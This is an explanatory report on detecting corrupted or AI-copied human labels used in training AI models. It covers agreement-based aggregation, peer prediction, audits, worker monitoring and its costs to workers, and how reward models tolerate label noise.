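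Three labellers form three pairs, which is enough to find three accuracies. Suppose labellers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of a are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

(2p₁ − 1)² = a₁₂ × a₁₃ / a₂₃ = 0.64

Since 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, labeller 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The three accuracies are therefore either 90%, 80% and 70%, or 10%, 20% and 30%. Both sets fit the labels equally well, because labellers with the lower accuracies would produce the same pattern of agreement as labellers with the higher ones.

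The argument therefore has three premises. Labellers' errors must be independent, or the multiplication isn't valid. Most labellers must do better than chance, or there is no reason to choose the higher set of accuracies. And each item must have one true answer, or accuracy is undefined. All three are reasonable for honest people who answer factual questions separately, but corruption and differences of taste can make them false.

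### When the honest labeller looks worst

When labellers use the same AI, their errors are no longer independent. Suppose labeller 1 reads every item and is right 90% of the time, while labellers 2 and 3 paste in answers from the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time. Labellers 2 and 3 agree with each other on every item and with labeller 1 on 74% of items. The formula then estimates accuracy at 100% for labellers 2 and 3 and 74% for labeller 1. A developer who dropped the lowest-rated labeller would lose the most accurate one, who was also the only one doing the work.

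The same thing can happen with AI judges. Kohli applied Dawid–Skene to the nine judges whose errors were closely correlated. On one set of sentence pairs, the method was right 71% of the time, no better than the 72% that a majority vote had reached on such questions. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, so no weighting of their votes could have corrected those.

Collusion can violate the assumption that most labellers beat chance. Suppose three of five labellers coordinate on the wrong answer to every item, and the other two are honest and right 80% of the time. The model treats the colluders' answers as correct and estimates the honest pair's accuracy at only 20%. It then flips the honest pair's labels, as a developer might for someone who had misread the scale, and counts them as support for the colluders. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the model fails if too many labellers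 are adversarial, although they found no sign of adversarial labelling in their own data.

The assumption that each prompt has one true answer fails when labellers really disagree. Suppose ten people compare a gentle answer with a blunt one on many prompts, and six always prefer the gentle answer while four always prefer the blunt one. Dawid–Skene would treat "gentle" as the truth and the four as always wrong, then reverse their labels and assign the gentle answer a probability close to one on every prompt. The result would hide the 60–40 split, even though nobody misreported anything and the corruption rate is zero.

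A developer could try to model the two groups separately instead, but this would take more than comparisons of two responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying groups with different preferences requires rankings of three or more. For example, suppose half of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the people in the second. If each person makes only one comparison, the labels from the two populations look the same.

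Researchers have had more success relaxing the independence premise, mainly for AI judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between pairs of judges. *JABER* (2026) describes a quality check that jointly estimates whether the current label is correct and whether the judges share a bias, updating both estimates as new judgements arrive.

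When labellers agree, it helps to consider both that they may have judged separately and that they may have used the same source. Suppose three labellers give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. Their answer has a 98% chance of being right if they judged separately, but only an 80% chance if they used the same source. If a developer starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely, the agreement raises the probability of a shared source to 66%, because labellers with a shared source always agree. The answer then has an 86% chance of being right.

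### Finding labellers who do not fit the model

Colluders agree unusually often, and the simple model offers a test for this. If errors are independent, any four labellers should satisfy

a₁₂ × a₃₄ = a₁₃ × a₂₄

Suppose labellers 1 and 2 are honest, labellers 3 and 4 copy one chatbot, and all four are right 80% of the time. The left side is 0.36 × 1, or 0.36, and the right side is 0.36 × 0.36, or 0.13. The mismatch shows that some pair shares its errors, but not which pair. The same numbers would arise if labellers 3 and 4 were always right and labellers 1 and 2 copied each other's mistakes.

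Traganitis and Giannakis use a more general version of this idea. Their method calculates how often every pair of labellers agrees, then looks for a group whose agreement rates fit the Dawid–Skene pattern. This splits the labellers into two groups. To decide which group is honest, the developer must either assume that most labellers are honest or know one labeller who is. With one known honest labeller and three answer categories, the method needs about ten honest labellers, so in principle most of a crowd of 60 could be adversaries.

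Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method on 60 simulated labellers, each of whom labelled about a fifth of 5,000 items. The adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the correct answer on the rest. As the share of adversaries rose, the accuracy of ordinary Dawid–Skene quickly fell to 50%. The new method with one trusted labeller did better than the alternatives for most shares of adversaries. They also turned some of the labellers in six real datasets into simulated adversaries. The results were similar, although the method's accuracy dipped on some datasets when only 10% of labellers were adversaries.

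The method works best against adversaries who corrupt many items. In another test, 30% of the crowd were adversaries who made ordinary mistakes on the items they weren't targeting. When they corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in one group and found no adversaries. This weakness matters for targeted corruption, where a saboteur may falsify 2% of labels or fewer. The method also assumes that adversaries can't see honest labellers' answers, which might not hold for an insider at a vendor.

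### Paying for surprising agreement

Peer prediction scores labellers by how much their answers help predict other people's answers. A developer can use the score to set pay, so the method has to work even when labellers know about it and try to exploit it.

Paying labellers whenever they match a colleague fails that test. In the table of 1,000 outputs, an honest labeller matches another honest labeller 82% of the time, but someone who marks everything as harmless without reading it matches an honest labeller 86% of the time.

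Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, fix this with the correlated agreement mechanism, which extends earlier work by Dasgupta and Ghosh. For two possible answers, the score is

(agreement on the same question) − (agreement across different questions)

To calculate the second term, the mechanism takes one labeller's answer to one question and another labeller's answer to a different question, and checks whether they match. The honest labeller scores 0.82 − 0.76, or about 0.06, which is also the numerator of kappa. The labeller who always answers "harmless" matches 86% of the time both on the same question and across different ones, and so scores zero. A labeller who flips a coin also averages zero. Labellers must not know in advance which questions the mechanism will use for which term.

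The subtraction also helps the doctor who noticed a drug interaction that only three colleagues in ten would spot. Suppose doctors mark 10% of all answers as harmful. If she marks this one as harmful, she has a 30% chance of matching a colleague's label on the same answer and a 10% chance of matching one on an unrelated answer, so her expected score is +0.2. If she marks it as harmless, the chances are 70% and 90%, for a score of −0.2. She therefore expects a higher score for answering honestly, even though she expects most colleagues to disagree with her. But if she thinks that only one colleague in 20 would spot the danger, marking the answer as harmful has an expected score of −0.05, so the mechanism still discourages doctors from reporting problems that very few colleagues would spot.

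When a question has more than two possible answers, correlated agreement counts two answers as agreeing if they appear together on the same question more often than on different questions. On a five-point scale, a 2 and a 3 might count as agreement. Exact matching would instead give graders a reason to merge neighbouring grades. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given one another. The condition that makes honesty the best strategy under exact matching held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of the questions with more than three.

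Correlated agreement provably gives no combination of strategies a higher expected score than honesty by everyone, and gives anyone who answers without looking at the items an expected score of zero. The proof assumes that labellers care only about their pay, so it doesn't cover saboteurs.

Preference comparisons need a different design, because which response appears first is arbitrary. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) develops one that asks each person to judge a single pair. It assumes that if response A is better than response B, people should prefer A to a third response C more often than they prefer B to C. This always holds under the Bradley–Terry model, but real preferences are sometimes circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI systems. A language model predicts one model's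 answer after seeing another's, and the score depends on how much seeing the other model's answer improves the prediction.

### The trouble with cheap signals

Correlated agreement gives no protection against labellers who copy the same chatbot. Suppose each question has two possible answers, both equally common, and honest labellers are right 80% of the time. Two honest labellers agree on 68% of questions and match 50% of the time across different questions, so their score is the difference, 0.18. Two people who copy one chatbot always agree on the same question, so they score 0.5. The scheme would pay them almost three times as much as the honest pair, even though they did none of the work.

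Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, identified this problem long before ChatGPT, using the example of students who grade one another's essays. Without discussing it, the students could all base their grades on something easy to see, such as an essay's length or its grammatical mistakes. Gao and colleagues prove that no mechanism that uses only the students' reports, without prior information about what honest reports look like, can guarantee that students do best by reporting honestly. Such a mechanism cannot distinguish the information the teacher wants from any other information the students have in common.

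Cheating labellers can coordinate even better on a chatbot's answer than on essay length, because a chatbot can answer any question and often agrees with honest labellers. However, the chatbot's answer is also available to the developer, unlike a secret arrangement between students.

### Comparing only questions with the same AI answer

Zhang and colleagues modify correlated agreement to deal with labellers who copy an AI's answers. The developer has a reference AI answer the questions, then compares labels only across questions that the AI answered the same way. If the AI marked two outputs as harmful, a labeller who copied it will have marked both as harmful too. That labeller agrees with another labeller as often across the two questions as on the same one, so the score is zero. An honest labeller can still score above zero by noticing which of the two outputs the AI got wrong.

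Suppose, as before, that honest labellers and the AI are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. Among the outputs that the AI marked as harmful, 80% are harmful, and an honest labeller marks 68% as harmful (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two honest labellers agree 68% of the time when they label the same output and 56% of the time when they label different outputs (0.68² + 0.32²). Their score is therefore 0.12. The calculation for outputs that the AI marked as harmless gives the same result.

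| Pair of labellers | Ordinary correlated agreement | Compared within the same AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One honest, one copying the AI | 0.18 | 0 |
| Two copying the AI | 0.50 | 0 |

Honest labellers' scores shrink as the AI improves, because it makes fewer errors for them to notice. If the AI were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, two honest labellers would score only 0.03. With 180 questions per person, chance would typically shift a score by about 0.05, so an honest labeller would often be indistinguishable from a copier. Zhang and colleagues say their method suits questions on which human judgement is still the standard, and warn that it could reward the wrong kind of agreement if AI far surpassed people.

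### How well it detects copying

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real labels. In one, crowd workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other had 10,461 preference comparisons on a five-point scale, each judged by two ordinary labellers and two experts.

Nobody knew who had cheated in the real data, so Zhang and colleagues treated everyone as honest and replaced some people with simulated cheats. Up to 20% of labellers copied an AI, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% usually gave the most common answer. The results below are for cheats who copied GPT-4. Each figure is the chance that an honest labeller scores higher than a cheat, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

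| Labels | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene | Compared within the same AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The new method's lead was small on the comments and large on preferences, where it was also much more dependable. In the worst tenth of trials on preferences, it scored at most 0.77 and Dawid–Skene at most 0.41, so Dawid–Skene tended to rate the cheats above the honest labellers in those trials. A fourth alternative, which counted agreement only where it differed from the AI's answer, averaged 0.70 on preferences.

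However, the large lead on preferences appeared only with GPT-4. When the cheats copied GPT-3.5 or one of three small open models, Dawid–Skene did about as well as the new method or better. With GPT-3.5, Dawid–Skene scored 0.96 and the new method 0.91. Copies of a weak model probably stand out as bad labels anyway, whereas GPT-4's labels agreed with people's well enough to pass. The new method is therefore most useful against copies of good models, which are also what labellers are most likely to use now. All five models in the tests are old, and nobody knows whether the new method would keep its lead with current ones.

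Even 0.85 is not accurate enough to justify dismissing anyone. If the scores of honest labellers and cheats follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of honest labellers catches about 43% of cheats. In a crowd where 10% cheat, about half of the people flagged would be honest. Someone who reads carefully but happens to agree with the AI would be at particular risk of being wrongly flagged.

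The developer can run the reference AI on only some of the questions. In almost all the tests, its answers to half of them were enough for the method to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and sometimes a fifth was enough. But the developer does have to choose a suitable model, because conditioning on one model's answers often leaves much of the correlation between a different model and human labellers. If the developer doesn't know which AI labellers are using, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score with each likely model and taking the lowest, since an honest labeller should score reasonably well with all of them. This worked well when they tested it with cheats who used two models.

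### Cheats who do some of the work

The results above apply to simple cheats, who either report their own judgement on an item or don't use it at all. A labeller could also do the work and then blend their judgement with the AI's answer, for instance by marking an output as harmful if either one is "harmful". To rule out a gain from every such strategy, the reference AI's answers would have to account for everything that copied labels have in common. Zhang and colleagues prove that if any correlation remains, blending can score higher than honesty in some cases.

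Their data show that some correlation remains. When they ran the same model several times, its answers were correlated even among questions with the same reference answer, presumably because the same items are borderline for the model each time. On the preference data, two sets of GPT-4 answers still had more in common than two people's answers did. The method could still detect labellers who copied GPT-4, probably because they were a minority and were mostly compared with honest people. If most labellers used GPT-4, copying it could again score higher than answering honestly.

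Zhang and colleagues consider blending unrealistic for people who only want to save effort, since it takes more work than labelling honestly, but a saboteur might think it worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting arbitrary cheating "may require substantial ground truth verifications", so the developer may again need known answers.

Gao and colleagues argue that a developer who has trusted judges may not need peer prediction. In their simpler scheme, a trusted person judges a random fraction of the items. The labeller's pay on those items depends on matching that person's judgements, and pay on the rest is fixed. Honesty is then the best strategy whatever other labellers do, so labellers gain nothing by coordinating. Gao and colleagues prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted judgements than combining such checks with any of the peer-prediction mechanisms they examined. They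 also report that a grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class. Agreement scores can still help a developer decide whose labels to check first. But the trusted judges have to work without AI, because otherwise the developer will be paying labellers to copy it.

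## Audits, work records and identity checks

A developer can also use its trusted judges to audit finished work. An auditor, whom the developer trusts more than the original labeller, judges a random sample of the items again. The auditor should do this before seeing the first label, because people tend to drift towards an answer they have already seen. An audit estimates how much bad work is left after routine review, in which a reviewer looks at every item, usually quickly, and rejects bad work before delivery. Because an audit covers only a sample, the developer can have an expert spend an hour on each item.

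### What a random sample can show

If a share f of the labels is false, the chance that n random items include no false ones is (1 − f)ⁿ. When an auditor finds no faults, the developer can rule out any value of f that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. With 95% confidence, then,

f < 3/n (approximately)

If an auditor finds no faults in a sample of 100 items, the overall fault rate is likely below about 3%. With a sample of 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.3%. These limits double if the auditor would miss half of any faults present.

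Finding a rare fault takes a large sample. Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model with false labels on 0.5% of comparisons. At that rate, an auditor has to check 598 comparisons for a 95% chance of finding at least one false label, because the chance of finding none is 0.995⁵⁹⁸, or just under 5%.

An auditor checking an answer key may need to come across only one false label, because they can show that the answer is wrong. With preference comparisons, the auditor probably won't recognise a false label. At *GDPval*'s 71% rate of honest agreement, the auditor would disagree with about 173 of 598 honest labels. If a saboteur had reversed three of them, the expected number of disagreements would rise to about 175, but chance alone typically shifts the count by 11. Telling the sabotaged set from an honest one would take about 187,000 audited comparisons, several times as many as Rando and Tramèr's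 whole dataset contained.

Auditing by topic works much better if the false labels are concentrated. In the earlier example of 1,000 false labels on a topic with 1,500 comparisons, an auditor who checks 30 comparisons will disagree with about 17 of the labels, compared with nine on an honestly labeled topic. But a dataset with 1,000 topics would need 30,000 checks, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each, and one or two honestly labeled topics would show as much disagreement by chance. A developer can more realistically audit a few topics that somebody might want to manipulate, such as elections or its competitors' products.

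### Records of how people work

Buyers also collect evidence about how labellers behave, most simply by recording how long they take. Someone who compares two 1,000-word answers in ten seconds can't have read them. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use named unusually fast work as a sign of it. Velutharambath and colleagues consider speed a robust sign of low effort, whether or not AI is the cause. They dropped replies to their own survey that took less than two minutes, compared with a median of about 14 minutes.

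A long completion time is much weaker evidence of care. A labeller can leave the page open while doing something else, and workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study spent longer on each item when they had an AI's suggestions.

Typing and pasting records are more direct evidence of copied text, but they can flag an honest labeller who drafts a critique in a word processor and pastes it in, and miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer from a phone. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues compared 12 tests and found that typing patterns did best, but those tests were meant to detect AI agents, not people who copy an AI's answer by hand. Typing records are also less useful when labellers only pick the better response, since they may type nothing.

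Some platforms record the screen as well. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice that Scale AI's Outlier platform published in August 2026. On monitored projects, the software captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. It can capture other tabs, notifications and personal messages. Outlier can suspend an account or withhold payment after an automated detection, in severe cases based on a single capture.

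Software that takes a screenshot every minute has a one-in-three chance of catching a 20-second look at a chatbot, so it would almost certainly catch at least one of ten such looks. It would never catch a chatbot used on a second device. With so many screenshots, even a tiny rate of false alarms matters. The median respondent in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had 29 paid hours a week, which would produce about 90,000 screenshots a year. If the software misread one screenshot in 100,000 as cheating, an honest person working those hours would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

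That error rate is invented, because no platform seems to have published a real one.

### Identity and qualifications

An identity check can't stop people from working on somebody else's account if the owner cooperates. AlgorithmWatch describes how a man in Kenya began to open an Outlier account with an undercover reporter's Spanish phone number. He used a residential proxy, a service that makes a connection appear to come from an ordinary home. Outlier then asked for a photo ID, and the reporters stopped there. The request would have blocked a stranger who had only a phone number, but not a Spanish resident willing to upload a real ID for a share of the pay.

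Repeated face scans make this arrangement harder to keep up, because the owner has to be available whenever the platform requires one. But a scan only identifies the person in front of the camera, who may not be the one choosing the labels.

Identity checks also exclude honest people. *Deplatformed and disconnected* reports that fewer than 20% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa have a valid passport, and that most of those passports lack the electronic features that verification services require. The paper is about platforms such as LinkedIn, but a data vendor with the same document rules would exclude the same people.

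Checking qualifications is less intrusive, since a vendor can ask a university to confirm a degree. The former Scale AI queue manager complained that nobody did. A confirmed degree makes it more likely that a worker can judge a hard item well, but it doesn't show whether they tried.

### Who reviews the reviewers

On the OpenAI projects that Cox described, contractors review the work of other contractors. The reviewers may be as tired or badly paid as the people they check, so their reviews need to be checked too.

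Suppose 10% of submitted labels are plainly bad. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of them and rejects no good work leaves 2.2% bad labels in the approved batch, while a reviewer who approves everything leaves 10%. In a random sample of 100 approved items, an auditor would expect to find about two bad labels from the first reviewer and ten from the second, which is usually enough to distinguish them. The developer can also test reviewers by hiding deliberately bad work in the review queue. Both methods still require trusting whoever does the final check, who should probably be on the developer's own staff and have no stake in how much work the vendor delivers.

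Vendors have published some of their rules, but very little about how well those rules work. Mercor tells contractors not to share accounts, delegate work, use AI without disclosure, connect through a VPN or tamper with Insightful, its monitoring software. It may reduce or reverse payment for violations. A promotional article on People Managing People describes Insightful's data as Mercor's "core source of truth for payment and compliance decisions". Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection". These statements don't include how many people the checks flag or how many of those turn out to be innocent.

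### Why half the flagged people can be innocent

Suppose 5% of labellers cheat, and a check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Among 1,000 labellers there are 50 cheats, and the check flags 45 of them. It also flags 5% of the 950 honest people, or about 48. The chance that a flagged labeller is innocent is therefore

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.51

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common cheating is. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of those on Mechanical Turk appeared to have used AI. If those were the true rates, 39% of the people the same check flagged on Prolific would be false positives, compared with 1% on Mechanical Turk. A vendor that tested its software on a platform where cheating is common would therefore overestimate how reliable its flags are on platforms where cheating is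 rarer.

A second check with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. It would flag about 41 of the 45 cheats again but only two or three of the 48 honest people, so about 5% of those flagged twice would be innocent. However, two checks often go wrong for the same reason. Someone who dictates their critiques because of a bad wrist will have an odd typing record and may also finish unusually fast. Repeating one check wrongly flags more honest people if a single failure counts against the labeller. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, an honest person has a 46% chance of failing at least one of 12 monthly checks.

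In practice, researchers act on weaker evidence than this. Velutharambath and colleagues report that of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 17 rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment, while 13 took no action against anyone. The most common grounds for suspicion were speed and an AI-like writing style. Only five had used an automated detector, though detectors are unreliable on short texts and would not have settled many cases.

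A developer can often protect its data without accusing anyone. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest analysing the results with and without the suspect answers. For preference data, that would mean training one reward model on all the labels and another without the flagged ones. If the two models behave alike, the developer has no urgent reason to decide who cheated. If they differ, it can pay someone it trusts to judge the flagged items again. This costs more than closing an account and won't deter future cheating.

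### What the checks cost workers

Scale AI's own files are evidence that wrongful bans happen. TechRepublic reports that Business Insider found company spreadsheets listing contractors' personal email addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "move all cheating taskers", and others listed contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned". The number of mistaken bans isn't public, though the lists suggest that someone at the company had noticed them. Anyone with the link could have read the accusations of cheating. Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of its documents.

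Contractors also complain that they can't contest a ban. In the petition *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, they allege that the company has closed hundreds of accounts without explanation or appeal and kept the balances. This is one side's account, and some signatories may have broken the rules, but secrecy makes it hard to tell. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects must keep their reasons secret, which also leaves innocent people with nothing specific to answer.

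The bluntest check is to exclude whole countries. In 2024 Scale AI's Remotasks platform closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. The company told the news site Rest of World that it did this for "enhanced security protocols", according to Gold in Computerworld. Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers document their own conditions, describes people who lost their savings when a payment service froze their accounts over claims that they had obtained Remotasks money improperly, then returned the money to Remotasks. *Nigeria’s AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* (Okeke, 2026) reports that the most valuable platforms still exclude Nigerians.

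Even if 20% of a country's labellers were spammers, excluding the country would shut out four honest people for every spammer. Exclusion may also defeat its purpose by encouraging workers to rent other people's accounts. Many of the people who wanted to rent an AlgorithmWatch reporter's account were Kenyan. AlgorithmWatch suggests this was because Remotasks had trained a large workforce in Kenya and then left, so these people knew the work but could no longer do it under their own names.

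Monitoring burdens even workers who are not accused of anything. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, according to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). The complaints concern tracking software on Outlier, repeated face scans and requests for personal data that the company allegedly never answered. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements in enough detail to replay a whole session.

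Scale AI called the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and said that Outlier discloses its practices and obtains contributors' consent. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo wrote. Some of the tools they describe could plausibly catch cheats, such as session replay, which might show that someone pasted in every answer. Others, such as a Facebook advertising tracker, do nothing for the quality of labels. noyb's lawyer questioned why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks contributors are working on.

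Once collected, this information can also be stolen or shared. Workers sued Mercor after a breach exposed their personal data, and their complaints also cover the company's monitoring, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace monitoring platforms and found that all nine shared details such as workers' names and email addresses with other companies. Leaks are also a security problem for a developer worried about sabotage, because an outsider could use a leaked list of its labelers to find people to bribe.

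### Strict monitoring or steadier jobs

The first argument for strict monitoring is that accounts are sold on a black market. People who buy labels on open platforms deal with strangers, some of whom are not who they claim to be, and cheats take work from honest people. Scale AI says its checks also protect clients' secrets and ensure accurate pay. Better detection could make punishment milder. By the earlier arithmetic, catching 20% of guesses instead of 5% would cut the penalty needed to deter guessing from $40 to $10, so the buyer could dock some pay instead of closing the account.

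The same arithmetic is a reason to offer steadier jobs. Someone whose job is worth $2,000 more to them than their next best option has no reason to guess to save $2 worth of effort, even if the employer catches only one guess in 500. Steady employment also gives people time to learn the task and colleagues to ask when an instruction is unclear. Of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and the two organisations argue that workers' lack of control over the job makes the resulting AI systems riskier. One researcher who replied to Velutharambath and colleagues preferred a small in-house group, with regular random checks of its work.

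Relying on trusted permanent staff also has risks. A small staff will have a narrower range of opinions than a crowd, and a saboteur with a permanent job may face less scrutiny than a contractor. Nobody seems to have compared trusted staff with monitored contractors using the same task and the same kind of people, so the choice rests on incentives and anecdotes. Permanent jobs probably make the most sense for audits and answer keys, where a few hundred judgements determine how a developer interprets the rest of its labels. Millions of routine comparisons are harder to move in-house, so a developer will need some monitoring for them. It could still drop the advertising trackers and have a person review the evidence before anyone loses pay.

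### Records that the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document where their data came from and how they labelled it. Providers of general-purpose models must document the type and origin of their training data and how they curated it. These duties concern procedures and datasets, so a provider could meet them by describing its labelling process well and still be unable to say who produced a particular label.

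Linking each label to the person who made it lets the developer remove that person's earlier work if a vendor catches them cheating. A code in place of a name is enough. It also helps to record the version of the instructions, what the labeller saw on the screen, whether the project allowed AI and whether anyone changed the label later, none of which requires a video of the labeller's desktop.

Privacy law limits how much more data a company can keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from collecting more personal data than they need and lets people ask for a copy of the data held on them. Scale AI emphasises consent in its public defence, but Popular AI points out that Scale's screen-monitoring notice relies on a different legal ground, "legitimate interests", which the company has to weigh against workers' rights. Contributors can refuse monitoring, but then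 they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, deals with wrongful accusations more directly. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account and gives the worker a right to written reasons and a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A review also needs evidence, and Outlier deletes ordinary screen captures after seven days unless it has selected them for an investigation. A labeller who learns of an accusation a month later may find that the session's other images, which might have explained the suspicious one, no longer exist.

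## How much label corruption training can absorb

Even a developer who uses every check described so far will train on some corrupted labels. The usual reason not to worry is that a reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, so false labels should largely cancel out while honest ones add up.

That holds if the errors are independent of one another, unrelated to the items' content, and limited to fewer than half of the labels, and if there is enough data to recover the signal from the honest labels. Random flips meet the first two conditions by design, because chance alone decides which labels get reversed.

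### The arithmetic of random flips

Suppose a share p of people prefers answer A to answer B, and noise then reverses a share ε of the labels at random. A recorded vote for A is either a true vote for A that stayed as it was or a true vote for B that got reversed, so the recorded share for A is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, the developer sees 74% for A instead of 90%. A's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which here reduces it from 40 points to 24. The same is true of every pair, so the order of the answers stays the same as long as ε is below one half. At one half every pair looks like a tie, and above one half every preference is reversed.

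Flipped labels do shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference for A corresponds to a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and a 74% preference to a gap of 1.05, so RLHF would push the language model less strongly towards A. The gap shrinks most for near-unanimous preferences. If 99% of people reject a dangerous answer, flipping 20% of the labels reduces this to 79% and the gap from 4.6 to 1.3, so the reward model scores the answer as only moderately bad. *ROPO* (2024) proves the same formula for DPO, assuming a flip rate below one half.

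More data can compensate for the smaller lead. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a lead that is 0.6 times as large takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many votes to establish. In general the factor is

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

This factor applies when preferences are almost evenly split. For a 90% preference it is closer to six, because clean votes on such a one-sided question vary little, but such a question needs few votes anyway. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives a matching result for DPO, in which label flips multiply the error by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2ε).

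| Labels flipped | A 90% preference appears as | Reward gap | Data needed for a close contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.5 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.0 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.7 | 6× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.3 | 25× |
| 45% | 54% | 0.2 | 100× |

Random clicking does half as much damage as flipping, so a dataset with 40% randomly clicked labels belongs in the 20% row.

A developer who knows ε can undo the flips on average. In the example, (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 gives back the true 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, sets out the equivalent correction for DPO, where the loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce:

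corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. The book puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, but such figures usually include honest disagreement, which it would be a mistake to correct for. If people really are split 80–20 and the developer assumes 20% of labels were flipped, the majority's corrected share is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6, or 100%, which erases the minority view.

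### What random flips do in experiments

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that flipping 30% of the training labels left reward models' accuracy largely intact but changed their confidence. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay high while the gaps between scores shrink.

Results for DPO are more mixed. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) measured how often models trained on Anthropic's public dataset favoured the response that people had preferred. The rate fell from 63.6% with no added flips to 55.2% with 40%. Guessing would score 50%, so the flips removed more than half of the models' advantage over guessing. By the formula, a dataset with 40% flips is about as useful as a clean one a twenty-fifth of its size, so the size of the drop isn't surprising. A variant of DPO designed to resist noise fell almost as far, from 66.2% to 58.8%,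 and most of its advantage over standard DPO was already present with no added flips.

The apparent damage can also depend on the opponent. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model trained with DPO beat Google's PaLM 2-L in 83.0% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were flipped and in 79.6% when 30% were. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead compared models trained on flipped labels with models trained on clean ones, so a 50% win rate would mean no harm. The models trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of the time with 10% flipped and 34.5% with 30%. The datasets and judges also differed, but a weakened model can easily keep beating a weak opponent while losing to the same model trained on clean labels.

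Label corruption can do harm that accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) found that one version of its method became slightly more accurate as label noise increased, while its win rate declined.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also tested a remedy that gives less weight to labels the model rates as implausible during training. With it, models trained on flipped labels beat those trained on clean labels at every flip rate, with an average win rate of about 54%. But the method reached 52.8% without any flips, so much of the gain did not come from repairing flipped labels. It reduced the weight of only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. Training can evidently recover from flips without finding most of them, but the weights are too inaccurate to justify accusing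 a labeller.

### The dispute over noisy rewards

Researchers disagree more sharply about reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. Human labels enter this training through the checker's answer key or tests.

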